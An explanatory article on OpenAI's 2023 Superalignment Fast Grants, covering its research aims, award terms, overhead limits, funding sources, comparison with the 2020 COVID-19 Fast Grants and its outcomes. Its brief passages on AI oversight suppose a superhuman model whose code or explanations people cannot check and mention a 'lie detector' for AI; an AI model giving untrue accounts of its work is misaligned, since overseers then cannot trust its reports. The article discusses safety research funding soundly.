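# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants: the December 2023 call, its terms and its design

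## What did OpenAI announce on 14 December 2023, and why?

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI opened Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for outside research on keeping AI systems safe once they are much smarter than people. It launched the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive and chairman of Google. Alignment means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, and superalignment is OpenAI's term for aligning systems far more capable than the people in charge of them. The name "Fast Grants" came from a 2020 fund for COVID-19 science.

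OpenAI opened the call with a post, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offering grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and a one-year fellowship to graduate students. OpenAI took applications until 18 February 2024. It particularly wanted newcomers and required no earlier work on alignment.

### The Superalignment team

The call came from a team that was five months old. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, announced the team, which was led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it with large amounts of computing power so that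 it could help align stronger systems, step by step. OpenAI was already appealing to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, but in July it was offering them jobs rather than grants.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power was vague from the start. Fortune (2024) spoke to half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. One said nobody ever told the team whether the figure meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before the fourth year.

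### The argument about human feedback

OpenAI's case for new methods starts from the way it trained its chatbots in 2023. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge a model's answers. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If people approve of a bad answer because they cannot see what is wrong with it, the training pushes the model towards more answers like it.

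In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk dated 9 December, Collin Burns (2023) explained the difficulty with an example from programming. When a 2023 coding assistant writes a line that doubles its input, anyone who reads code can see that an input of two gives four. A far more capable model might return code that nobody understands. The user then cannot tell whether the code follows the instructions, whether the model's explanation of it is true, or whether it is safe to run. OpenAI made the same point in the announcement, using the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code.

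OpenAI had sounded more certain in July, when it wrote that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". In December it wrote that RLHF "may no longer be sufficient", and Burns called the matter unclear. The later wording is better supported. Nobody had a superhuman model on which to try RLHF, and OpenAI had largely asserted the argument's two premises, that such models could arrive within ten years and that people would have no good way of checking their work. Burns was careful about the first, saying only that superhuman models were plausible enough to take seriously. The second was an open research question that OpenAI invited applicants to work on.

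### What OpenAI wanted to fund

OpenAI called that question scalable oversight, meaning the use of AI systems to help people judge work they cannot check alone. One model might point out faults in another's code, and a person would decide whether each fault is real. If this works, the million lines of code would be easier to check, but the person would need some reason to trust the reviewing model.

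Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. OpenAI asked whether researchers could use it to build a lie detector for AI, presumably a tool that would detect when a model's answer does not match the information it holds internally. It would help in the case Burns described, where a person can ask a model about its code but cannot check the reply.

Weak-to-strong generalization concerns how a strong model behaves when it is trained on a weaker supervisor's labels. Humans would be the weak supervisors of a superhuman system, so OpenAI wanted to know what such a model learns from flawed supervision and whether researchers can steer it.

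The announcement also has a looser list of topics: honesty, chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that led to its answer), adversarial robustness (whether a model resists attempts to make it misbehave), and evaluations and testbeds. Much of this was already in the team's July plan, which included scalable oversight, generalization, robustness and automated interpretability. The call does not mention the automated alignment researcher, which was the centre of that plan, although the work it requested from outsiders was meant to help build one.

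The team published its first paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, on the day of the call. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes how the researchers used a model of about GPT-2's ability to supervise the much stronger GPT-4. They trained the small model on correct labels for language tasks, then trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. GPT-4 outperformed the small model but did much worse than when it was trained on correct labels. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions, even those that contradicted the weak labels, it typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Burns described the gain as a teacher with about 60% accuracy producing a student with over 80%. But the method did not work on ChatGPT's preference data, the kind RLHF depends on, and OpenAI warned that future models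 may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's.

### From prizes to grants

A few days before the announcement, Burns said in a talk that OpenAI would give over $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the following year, and $7 million in grants for weak-to-strong generalization and other areas of superalignment. On 14 December, OpenAI instead announced $10 million in grants and no prizes. According to a note now above the transcript of the talk, the prize money went into the Fast Grants.

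The change seems to have come late, since Best of AI's summary of TechCrunch's launch report still mentions people who receive "grants and prizes" from OpenAI. The sums roughly fit, as $7 million and more than $2 million make more than $9 million. OpenAI must have either added the remainder or rounded up its first figure.

The note gives no reason for the change, but it mattered to the people OpenAI hoped to attract. A prize pays only the winners, and only after the work is done, so competitors must first find a salary and computing time elsewhere and accept that their research may earn nothing. A grant pays in advance based on a plan, so the funder carries the risk that the plan fails. A graduate student from another field, with no savings and no record in alignment, could take up a grant but might never be able to compete for a prize.

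Prizes have an advantage when the applicants are new, because the funder can judge finished work, while a grant committee has to guess who will do well from a proposal and a thin record. Burns also argued that weak-to-strong experiments need little computing power or preparation, so entering for these prizes would have taken fewer resources than research usually does. But the prizes covered only work that followed from one paper. Moving the money to grants made it available for interpretability and everything else on OpenAI's list, though it also meant OpenAI had to choose between more applications before anyone had produced a result.

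### The staff behind the call

OpenAI credited eighteen people with the announcement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, is listed first, followed by Leike, Sherry Lachman, Aleksander Madry, Chris Clark and Burns. The order probably reflects who did the work, since the list is not alphabetical and Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, comes thirteenth. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a short post on his own website, Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen".

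Aschenbrenner, Leike, Burns and Pavel Izmailov also co-wrote the weak-to-strong summary, which has eight authors. The same people were starting a line of research and raising money for others to join it, and OpenAI wrote that it was "especially excited" to support work of that kind. This is a normal way to build a field, but an applicant with doubts about the approach would have been writing to a team with a stake in it.

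### Who paid

It is unclear how OpenAI and Schmidt divided the $10 million. OpenAI wrote "in partnership" in its announcement and "together with" in its post on X, which appears in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*. Aschenbrenner thanked Schmidt "for the support". None of these statements included a figure for Schmidt's share. TechCrunch reported that "a portion" of the funding would come from Schmidt, if the summary on Best of AI is accurate.

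The one specific claim came from a commenter under Yadav's post about the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. The commenter wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, while OpenAI handled the publicity and administration. The commenter sounds like an insider but names no source, so the comment alone is weak evidence.

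Tax records give it some support. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023, the annual return that American nonprofits file and make public, reports $5,023,159 in contributions to the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, almost exactly half of the call's budget. The nonprofit had received $1,611 the year before, and OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024 reports $4,433. The nonprofit also reported no outstanding pledges at the end of 2023, so any contribution from Schmidt in that year's total had arrived by then, about two weeks after the launch.

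The call's money seems to have passed through this nonprofit and not only through the company. Kindora, a website that compiles data on grants, lists awards from the nonprofit with the purpose "Superalignment Research Grant". Chris Clark, one of the credited staff, is very likely the same Chris Clark who appears in the nonprofit's 2023 return as its secretary and treasurer.

One line in OpenAI's 2023 return is harder to reconcile with a $5 million gift from Schmidt. A nonprofit that qualifies as a public charity through broad support must total each private donor's gifts over five years and report any amount above 2% of its total support, a threshold of about $836,000 for OpenAI. If Schmidt or a private foundation of his had given the $5 million directly, OpenAI should have reported roughly $4.2 million on that line, but it entered zero. This does not rule Schmidt out, because money given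 through another public charity, such as one that manages donor-advised funds, would not count. The published return also doesn't show whether he was the donor, because American public charities may withhold donors' names from it.

The best estimate of Schmidt's share is still about half. It is based on an unsourced comment and a sum of the right size in the right year, though some or all of that sum could have come from somebody else. A payment to OpenAI in the tax returns of Schmidt's own foundations would settle the question.

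## What could applicants get, and on what conditions?

OpenAI's announcement gave the size of the awards, and a separate programme page linked to the research directions, an FAQ and a page called "Various fine print". An applicant could read the FAQ and the fine print in a few minutes.

### Award sizes

The grants of $100,000 to $2 million would run for one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a notice from the University of Technology Sydney to its researchers. Spread over two years, the largest grant would provide $1 million a year and the smallest $50,000 a year, which is less than OpenAI was offering a graduate student for living expenses.

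The $10 million could fund five grants at the $2 million maximum or 100 at the $100,000 minimum. It could also fund a mix of 28 awards, for example two grants of $2 million, six grants of $500,000 and 20 student fellowships of $150,000. OpenAI did not say in its terms how many awards it planned or how much it had set aside for students, so applicants could not tell whether a request for $1 million was ambitious or ordinary.

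OpenAI wanted to attract both the best machine learning researchers and newcomers, and with a fixed budget these aims compete. An established professor with a large group might spend $2 million well, but the same money would let 20 people try alignment research for the first time. The difficulty of predicting which newcomers will be good at it is a strong argument for making many small grants. The main argument against them is that a small grant can take nearly as much work to review and administer as a large one, and the staff behind this call had their own research to do.

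### The graduate fellowship

The one-year Superalignment Fellowship was worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI wrote in its FAQ that it generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students rather than through their universities, so the students could decide how to use it.

This would have helped a student whose supervisor works on something else and has no computing time to spare for alignment. Direct payment also avoids university overhead, but OpenAI limited overhead to 10%, so this would have saved at most about $6,800 of the $75,000. The bigger benefit was control over the money, which was the reason OpenAI gave for paying students directly. In return, the student would have to buy the computing time and keep the accounts, and OpenAI's FAQ has no advice on tax.

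The one-year fellowship also covered only a small part of a doctorate. OpenAI hoped to continue the programme if the first year went well, but did not promise that students could renew their fellowships. Students with larger computing needs could apply for an ordinary grant.

### Who could apply

OpenAI did not list companies among the groups it would fund, although it did not explicitly exclude them either.

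Some of the other rules come from grant directories and do not appear in OpenAI's announcement, FAQ or fine print. Grantable, one of these directories, carries a version of OpenAI's call with four additional points:

- OpenAI expected to be able to fund people and institutions in "most other countries as well", unless the law prevented it.
- Grants would last one to two years, as in the Sydney notice.
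- Applicants could ask for more than $2 million, but OpenAI did not expect to be able to support larger grants.
- The money was mainly for computing, salaries, students and human data, which usually means paying people to label examples or judge a model's answers.

OpenAI probably wrote the text itself. It uses "we" throughout and tells applicants to explain their spending in the budget section of the application form, so it may have come from that form. fundsforNGOs, another directory, has the same sentence about other countries with "we" changed to "they". The two directories probably copied one original, so their agreement adds little evidence. The Sydney notice is better evidence that non-Americans could apply, because an Australian university would have had little reason to organise applications if it thought they couldn't.

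### Writing the application

OpenAI expected many applications and advised people to be concrete, clear and concise. It wanted applicants to describe their background, what they planned to work on, and why the work mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses that term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The main application was supposed to be short, with longer material attached or linked. One person could join several applications as long as each form mentioned the others.

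OpenAI also asked applicants how many years they would spend the money over, with a separate budget for each year and dates for any milestones. Preparing this plan might take an afternoon for a two-year project with one student and some rented computing. It is harder for somebody new to the field, who has to guess how long an unfamiliar kind of experiment will take.

The advice was still helpful to newcomers. A researcher from another part of machine learning could describe a concrete experiment without a long list of alignment papers. Explaining why the experiment mattered for alignment would be harder, but OpenAI had at least published a list of research directions to start from.

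### The limit on overhead

OpenAI limited overhead at colleges and universities to 10% of a project's direct costs, such as salaries and computing. Overhead, also called indirect costs, covers a university's buildings and administration. A project with $500,000 of direct costs could include at most $50,000 of overhead, for a total of $550,000. The fine print has no such limit for nonprofits.

American universities negotiate much higher rates with the federal government. Berkeley, which later received one of the grants according to Kindora, had a rate of 60.5% for on-campus research in 2023–24, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). At that rate, $500,000 of direct costs would bring in $302,500 of overhead, about six times what OpenAI allowed. UCLA's rate was 57% for the year from July 2023, which would bring in $285,000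 on the same direct costs.

These figures are somewhat too high for most real projects, because the federal rules described in UCSF's *What are the Facilities & Administrative (F&A) Cost Rate for Industry-Sponsored Projects?* apply the rate to only part of the direct costs. They exclude most of the value of a large subcontract, for example. Even so, Berkeley would have to exclude about five sixths of the $500,000 to bring the charge at its usual rate down to $50,000.

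The limit on overhead left more of OpenAI's money for research. Out of a $2 million grant, a university could keep about $180,000 for overhead, leaving $1.82 million for research. At Berkeley's full overhead rate, only about $1.25 million would be left. The university still has to maintain its buildings and pay its administrators, so it must cover the shortfall from other funds. The University of California objects to this arrangement in its policy, which requires principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories and are responsible for their grants, to seek full overhead from every sponsor.

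That explains why OpenAI told applicants to clear the 10% limit with their universities before applying. A professor at Berkeley could write a short proposal in a few days but would also need the agreement of an office that normally asked for six times as much. For some applicants, getting that agreement may well have been the slowest step.

OpenAI has kept a similar limit in later programmes. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), a $5 million call from September 2026, allows overhead of up to 10% of each grant. The newer limit is slightly more generous, since 10% of a whole grant is about 11% of its direct costs.

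### How long applicants would wait

The call was open for 66 days and closed on 18 February. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of closing, by 17 March, and aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval. An applicant approved on the last day could therefore expect payment by 17 April.

The length of the wait depended on when a person applied. The UTS notice set an internal deadline of 9 February because the university's grants team submitted all applications. Researchers there had nine fewer days to write and waited nine days longer.

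| Latest date under OpenAI's timetable | Applied 14 December | Submitted to UTS 9 February | Applied 18 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, 17 March | 94 days | 37 days | 28 days |
| Payment, 17 April | 125 days | 68 days | 59 days |

These are the longest waits the timetable allowed, but OpenAI did not promise to review applications as they arrived, so applicants had no obvious reason to apply early. A sensible applicant would have used most of the 66 days to improve the proposal. If many did, OpenAI would have received most of the applications near the deadline and had about four weeks to judge them.

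OpenAI opened another call on the same day, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), which offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for work on AI systems that can pursue complex goals with little supervision. Applications closed on 20 January, and OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on 9 February. Someone who applied on the first day would wait up to 57 days for a decision, compared with up to 94 for the Superalignment grants.

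The comparison is a little unfair, because the largest agentic grant was as big as the smallest Superalignment grant, and the agentic projects were supposed to take three to eight months. A funder should look harder at a request for $2 million. Most of the difference in timing comes from the longer application window for Superalignment grants. After applications closed, OpenAI allowed itself 20 days to decide on the agentic grants and 28 days for the Superalignment grants. The longer window extended well beyond the Christmas holidays and gave people time to find collaborators and get their universities' approval.

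### Between approval and payment

A successful applicant first received preliminary approval, which was not yet a commitment to pay. OpenAI would then confirm some details, carry out final checks, give formal approval and ask the recipient to sign a grant agreement. It had promised an answer within four weeks, but it only aimed to complete these steps within one month. A careful applicant would have waited for formal approval before hiring anyone.

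OpenAI linked to a standard agreement but said that in many cases it would negotiate different terms, and that applying did not mean accepting the standard ones. It expected its funding for universities to be a "gift" in most cases. Universities generally treat money as a gift when the donor asks for little in return, and as a sponsored project when the funder wants specific results or controls how the work proceeds. Gifts are usually quicker to accept because there is less to negotiate. Treating the money as a gift may also have made the overhead limit easier to accept, because universities do not normally charge their full negotiated overhead rate on gifts.

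Although the grants were gifts, OpenAI planned to pay some of them in yearly instalments, with a "lightweight" review of progress before each further payment. It would decide case by case which grants to pay this way. A lab with a two-year grant of $600,000 might receive $300,000 at the start and the rest only if OpenAI was satisfied after the first year. The review lets OpenAI stop funding a project that makes too little progress, which is useful when many recipients are new to the subject. But it makes it riskier for the lab to take on a student or researcher for two years, and OpenAI did not publish what would count as enough progress.

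### Reports, publication and support

After paying a grant, OpenAI asked the recipient for a brief email every quarter and a write-up of the research at the end. A paper would normally count as the write-up, so researchers who already planned to publish had little to write beyond the emails.

OpenAI also expected recipients to publish their results or otherwise make them public. The FAQ and fine print contain no exception for results that are disappointing or might embarrass OpenAI. This condition is useful because companies hold much of the relevant knowledge in the field, and because publishing a failed method can save other people from trying it.

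The wording was looser than in *Democratic inputs to AI*, an OpenAI programme from earlier in 2023 that offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. Recipients of those grants had to publish a report by a fixed date and make their code and other intellectual property public. The Superalignment terms do not mention code or data, so a recipient could apparently satisfy them with a paper whose experiments others could not easily repeat. The terms are firmer than those of the 2026 call on teenagers, in which OpenAI encourages publication but does not require it.

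OpenAI also said it would invite recipients to a group on the chat service Slack with its own researchers and other people working on alignment. It planned office hours and other chances to discuss research with its staff. For a newcomer, this could have mattered almost as much as the money, because a short conversation with an experienced researcher can prevent months of work on a question that others have already answered. But OpenAI did not offer assigned mentors or say how often it would hold office hours.

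OpenAI also did not offer access to its models in the FAQ or fine print. In the agentic call, it said it might add credits for its API, the service through which programmers use its models. A Superalignment recipient could spend grant money on the API, but money alone would not let them examine GPT-4's internal parameters, which OpenAI did not release. Researchers in interpretability, one of the main subjects of the Superalignment call, would have had to work on models whose parameters were available to them.

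### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI told applicants which subjects it preferred and that it liked clear, concrete proposals. Its announcement, FAQ and fine print do not identify the reviewers or specify whether any would come from outside OpenAI. They also do not explain how reviewers would choose between applications, including whether a strong record would count for more than an original idea. None of them mentions conflicts of interest or feedback for rejected applicants.

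OpenAI was more open about this in its other call of the same day, for the agentic grants. It said it would consider the relevance of the work, the proposed methods, the applicants' background and skills, and the project's fit with OpenAI's mission. Even a general list like this would have helped a newcomer to the Superalignment call, who might reasonably have wondered how much a thin record would hurt their chances.

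By 2026, OpenAI was publishing much more detail. Its call for research on teenagers lists ten criteria, including scientific rigour, feasibility and the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. Applicants must disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI says "a panel of internal experts and advisors" will review the proposals but does not name the panel's members.

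Loose criteria can make sense in a new field because a detailed scoring system can favour applicants who know how to write for it, and reviewers may reject an unusual proposal for doing poorly on one item. But OpenAI could have kept its criteria loose and still disclosed what type of reviewer it would use. Applicants who doubted the team's own approach had the most reason to ask who would judge their proposals.

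## How closely did the call follow the Fast Grants of 2020?

Three people started Fast Grants in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research: Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University; Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe; and Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley. They ran it through the Mercatus Center, Cowen's research centre at George Mason. OpenAI used the fund's name and several of its rules, but it sought different applicants and allowed itself much more time to reply.

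### How the 2020 fund worked

The founders of Fast Grants had expected the American government to fund urgent research within days. In a 2021 essay for the venture capital firm a16z, they wrote that they instead found leading virologists waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. About ten days after having the idea, they launched the fund with an application form that took less than 30 minutes to complete. They promised decisions within 48 hours and offered grants of $10,000 to $500,000.

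Only principal investigators at academic institutions could apply to the 2020 Fast Grants. According to Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, they also had to be already working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months. The fund preferred cheap projects with quick results. Winners could spend the money on anything that sped up COVID-19 science, and could choose whether it went to them or to their university.

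The founders recruited 20 reviewers, most of them early in their careers. At least three reviewed each winning application, but they did not have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful application, and consensus matters a lot. An unusual proposal with one enthusiastic supporter and one sceptic therefore had a better chance at Fast Grants than at the NIH.

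The founders estimated that each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the work. That comes to 400 to 800 hours in total, or about four to eight minutes for each of the more than 6,000 applications. Since every winning application had at least three reviews, many of the rejected ones probably got only a few minutes. The founders admitted that they had aimed to find promising projects rapidly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness".

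### What the founders reported

The organizers of the 2020 Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 within a week. By the end of 2020 they had raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants. About 4% of applicants succeeded, and the average grant was about $190,000. Fortune (2023) reported that all the money had been distributed by January 2022.

The founders wrote that they gave out the first round of grants within 48 hours. In *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2*, a donor who directed $100,000 to the fund similarly described reviews and responses "on a rolling 48-hour basis". But Cowen wrote in his 2020 Marginal Revolution post, *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update*, that the fund had opened eight days earlier and had made 40 awards the day before, worth about $7 million. Making so many awards in one day,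 a week after the launch, suggests that the fund decided on them as a batch and that some applicants waited longer than 48 hours. The fund was still very quick. By June it had committed about $21 million to 127 projects and paused applications, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*.

When the fund opened its second call in July 2020, after three months of operation, it gave itself 14 days to respond. *Fast Grants*, a page from the Audacious Project, one of the funders, had described a 48-hour response as part of the plan. The fund explained the longer deadline by saying that many of the obvious projects were already under way and that new submissions often deserved deeper analysis.

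The fund supported some useful research, including a saliva test for COVID-19 developed at Yale, and helped increase virus sequencing in the United States roughly sixfold around the beginning of 2021. The founders acknowledged that it did not make the vaccines available sooner and that many grants did not seem to have led to useful discoveries.

The founders of the 2020 Fast Grants surveyed recipients to find out how much difference the money had made. Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The founders did not report how many replied. They asked only winners, who had reason to be grateful and could only guess what they would have done without the money. The founders doubted the 64% figure, writing that most of these scientists might have found the money eventually. Their best guess was that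 the fund had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months.

A survey of the more than 5,000 rejected applicants would have been more informative. Some must have come close to winning, and if most of those had found money elsewhere within a few months, the 64% figure would be far too high.

### Where OpenAI got the name

Little written evidence links the call to the 2020 Fast Grants. The newsletter Smol AI described Jan Leike's new grant initiative as "inspired by Patrick Collison's Fast Grants" in its issue of 14 December 2023, but did not quote Leike. OpenAI did not mention the 2020 fund in its announcement or on its programme page, and Aschenbrenner did not mention Collison in his own post.

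Still, the newsletter is almost certainly right. OpenAI's programme had the same name, the same limit on overhead and very similar reporting rules. Schmidt also connects the two programmes, because his organisation Schmidt Futures helped fund the 2020 one. He may have suggested the model to OpenAI, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Cowen, like OpenAI, considered prizes before grants. He and Mercatus opened a prize fund for COVID-19 work in March 2020 and added the grants a month later with over $10 million from a group of donors, according to Mercatus Center's *Mercatus' Emergent Ventures Launches Fast Grants to Fight COVID-19*.

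The founders of Fast Grants took as their model the National Defense Research Committee, which organised American military research during the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, who led the committee, recalled in his memoir that it could review a project within a week and that its director could authorise the project the next day. OpenAI kept the word "fast" but planned a much slower process than either Fast Grants or the committee.

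### The terms side by side

| | Fast Grants (2020) | OpenAI's call |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | Over $10 million | $10 million |
| Size of awards | $10,000 to $500,000 | $100,000 to $2 million, or $150,000 for a graduate student |
| Who could apply | Principal investigators already working on COVID-19 | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students, including newcomers |
| Application | Form taking under 30 minutes | Short main application, with a budget for each year |
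| Timing | Continuous review during two open calls | One deadline, 18 February 2024 |
| Promised decision | 48 hours, later 14 days | Within four weeks of the deadline |
| Length of project | Useful within six months | One to two years |
| Progress reports | A paragraph a month for six months | A brief email each quarter, then a write-up |
| Publication | A preprint of every paper sent to a journal | Results published or otherwise made public |
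| University overhead | At most 10% | At most 10% of direct costs |

OpenAI followed the 2020 fund most closely in what it asked of recipients after the award. A recipient would send OpenAI about eight short emails over two years, compared with six paragraphs for a Fast Grant. The publication rules differed a little more. The 2020 fund required scientists to post a preprint, a public draft of a paper, as soon as they submitted it to a journal, so that other researchers could read it months earlier. That rule covered only papers that scientists had written, whereas OpenAI expected recipients to publish their results in some form, which would include the results of failed experiments.

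Fast Grants took its 10% limit on overhead from the Gates Foundation's policy, so many universities had encountered the rule before OpenAI adopted it. Berkeley was one of the main recipients in 2020, so its administrators had already accepted grants with a limit far below their usual rate. That should have made OpenAI's terms easier to approve there than at a university without that experience.

OpenAI gave recipients less freedom over the money than the 2020 fund did. A scientist with a 2020 Fast Grant could move it to a different COVID-19 project if the first one stalled. Under OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, later instalments could depend on a review of progress. The founders of the 2020 fund would probably have disliked this, since 78% of recipients in their survey said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. But OpenAI's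 largest grant was four times as big as the 2020 fund's largest and was meant to last much longer, so OpenAI would lose more if a project went wrong.

Neither funder published much about how it chose grant recipients. The 2020 fund at least told applicants that biomedical scientists would review their work, though it kept the reviewers' names private. It also promised to list every recipient who agreed and to report how much it had given away. OpenAI made no such promise in its announcement, FAQ or fine print. The earlier fund was no better on conflicts of interest. Its published terms contain no rule about them, and Hsu, one of its founders, is on its list of recipients for research on COVID-19 biomarkers.

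### Established scientists and newcomers

The difference in who could apply probably matters more than any other in the table, because it affects how quickly reviewers can judge an application. A virologist already studying COVID-19 in April 2020 had a laboratory, staff and a track record, so reviewers mainly had to decide whether more money would speed up the work. OpenAI wanted proposals from people who had never worked on alignment, so its reviewers also had to decide whether those applicants could do the research.

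The founders described their grants as "low-hanging fruit" and "the most obvious bets". OpenAI's announcement also described alignment research as having low-hanging fruit, but an unknown applicant can be hard to assess quickly even when the research problem is easy. A graduate student with a good idea for an interpretability experiment would have been a much less obvious bet than a coronavirus laboratory that needed money for reagents, and graduate students could not apply in 2020.

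The founders of the 2020 Fast Grants had hoped to find good work outside the most prestigious universities, and they did not score an applicant's institution. Even so, a large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions. The founders thought this was because famous scientists were short of money too. Reviewers with a few minutes per application may also have trusted names they recognised. If so, a short form and a quick decision could work against the newcomers OpenAI hoped to attract.

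### How fast was "fast"?

The founders of Fast Grants, who were arguing for reform, said the NIH usually takes between 200 and 600 days to decide on an application. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* supports their range. It puts the wait for an R01, one of the agency's major grants, at about 8 to 20 months, after more than three months of writing. OpenAI's timetable allowed a wait of at most 94 days, less than half the low end of the founders' range.

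The Superalignment call looks much slower than the fund it was named after. Waits of 28 to 94 days are 14 to 47 times as long as the 48 hours of Fast Grants, and two to nearly seven times as long as the 14 days of the second call.

The Long-Term Future Fund is a fairer comparison because it is closer to OpenAI's field, supporting research on AI safety and other long-term risks. In their report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues gave a median response time of 29 days. OpenAI promised almost exactly the same wait to those who applied at the deadline, but those who applied first could wait about three times as long. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged only about $37,000, though. OpenAI's process was quick for a grant of $1 million, but not unusually fast for an alignment researcher who wanted a small sum.

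### The case for and against a single deadline

OpenAI's earliest applicants did most of their waiting before the call closed. Fixed rounds are also one reason the NIH is slow. Its review committees typically meet three times a year, so the first review starts about four months after a scientist applies. The Federation of American Scientists proposed monthly or bimonthly meetings for one type of smaller grant and estimated that this would cut the minimum wait from nine months to two or three.

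OpenAI nevertheless had good reasons to collect the applications first. One grant of the maximum size would use a fifth of the budget, so a reviewer who approved one in December might have too little left for two better proposals in February. The 2020 fund ran a smaller risk because its largest grant was 5% of its starting money and donors kept adding more.

The deadline also gave newcomers time to prepare. The first call of 2020 drew thousands of applications within days and later closed because there were so many. That pace suited scientists who already had a project and only needed money. A physicist who first heard of weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023 would have needed several weeks to read about it and think of an experiment. If OpenAI had approved good proposals as they arrived until the money ran out, people already in the field would have had a large advantage.

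The OpenAI call was also less urgent. In April 2020 a week's delay could lead to deaths, while OpenAI was worried about systems it thought might arrive within ten years. The founders of Fast Grants did not recommend 48-hour decisions for every situation.

The delay may still have lost OpenAI strong applicants who were ready in December but had taken other jobs by March. A single round also gave OpenAI no chance to learn from its first grants before it made the rest. The 2020 fund learned between its two calls, lengthening the review and asking the first winners to nominate other scientists' projects. The second call was to stay open only until the fund had enough good applications, according to UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020), a notice to the university's researchers. Somebody whose experiment was not ready in April could try again in July, but OpenAI's applicants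 had no second date.

The second Fast Grants call promised an answer within 14 days but let the fund approve an outstanding application immediately. OpenAI could have had most of the benefits of both systems by keeping its February deadline and doing the same for small requests, since a $100,000 grant would have left 99% of the budget for later applicants. For the larger grants, waiting until everyone had applied was the better choice. OpenAI has since moved towards a mix of the two systems, combining a closing date with rolling review in its 2026 call on teenagers.

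### The argument over one more question

OpenAI also asked for short applications, the other part of the Fast Grants model. Fast Grants proposals were no longer than two pages, and reviewers told the Federation of American Scientists that this was more than enough to judge them.

Jacob Rintamaki, a blogger, proposed adding a question to OpenAI's application form and suggested that other alignment funders consider the idea too. He wanted applicants to think harder at the start about something he believed they were neglecting. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected: "This is how you turn a fast grants program into an NIH process!" The commenter thought a form should help the funder identify the best applicants as quickly as possible, and that Rintamaki had badly underestimated the downsides of using it to change how people think.

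Answering one question takes far less work than three months of writing, so the comparison with the NIH is exaggerated. But the commenter was right that the question wastes applicants' time, because everyone has to answer it and most will not get a grant. If 1,000 people each spent an hour on it and 50 won, the unsuccessful applicants would have spent 950 hours on it. The Federation of American Scientists cites systematic reviews which found that shorter and simpler applications barely change which projects win, so an extra question probably would not improve the selection much.

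Rintamaki could fairly reply that he wanted better research, and that studies of funding decisions cannot measure whether a question improves an applicant's plans. But OpenAI could have asked only the winners the same question, after choosing them. They would have had more time to think about it, and the other applicants would not have had to answer.

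## What happened after applications closed?

OpenAI received about 2,700 applications and funded 50, according to two institutions whose staff won grants. OpenAI does not appear to have published these figures or a list of winners. Most of the other public evidence is in a tax return that accounts for about half of the $10 million.

### Applications and answers

The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago gave both figures in a *Research Highlight* profile of Zhiyuan Li, an assistant professor there. A 2024 University of Virginia press release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems*, repeated them. Both institutions probably got the numbers from OpenAI, so the two count as one source, though neither had a reason to invent them.

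A little under 2% of applications therefore succeeded, less than half the rate in the 2020 Fast Grants. If each of the 2,650 unsuccessful applications took ten hours, including the yearly budgets OpenAI asked for, applicants spent 26,500 hours on them, or about 13 years of full-time work.

OpenAI had allowed four weeks for review. At ten minutes per reading, reading every application once would have taken 450 hours. Having three people read each one would have taken 1,350 hours, enough to occupy more than eight people full time for the four weeks. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how many reviewers it used.

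It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to answer everyone by 17 March. The earliest dated award went to Li and Sanjeev Arora, a Princeton professor, whom OpenAI named as joint recipients in April 2024, according to TTIC. OpenAI may have been late, or the April date could equally be that of formal approval, which OpenAI aimed to give within a month of the first answer. No public record shows when the rejected applicants heard.

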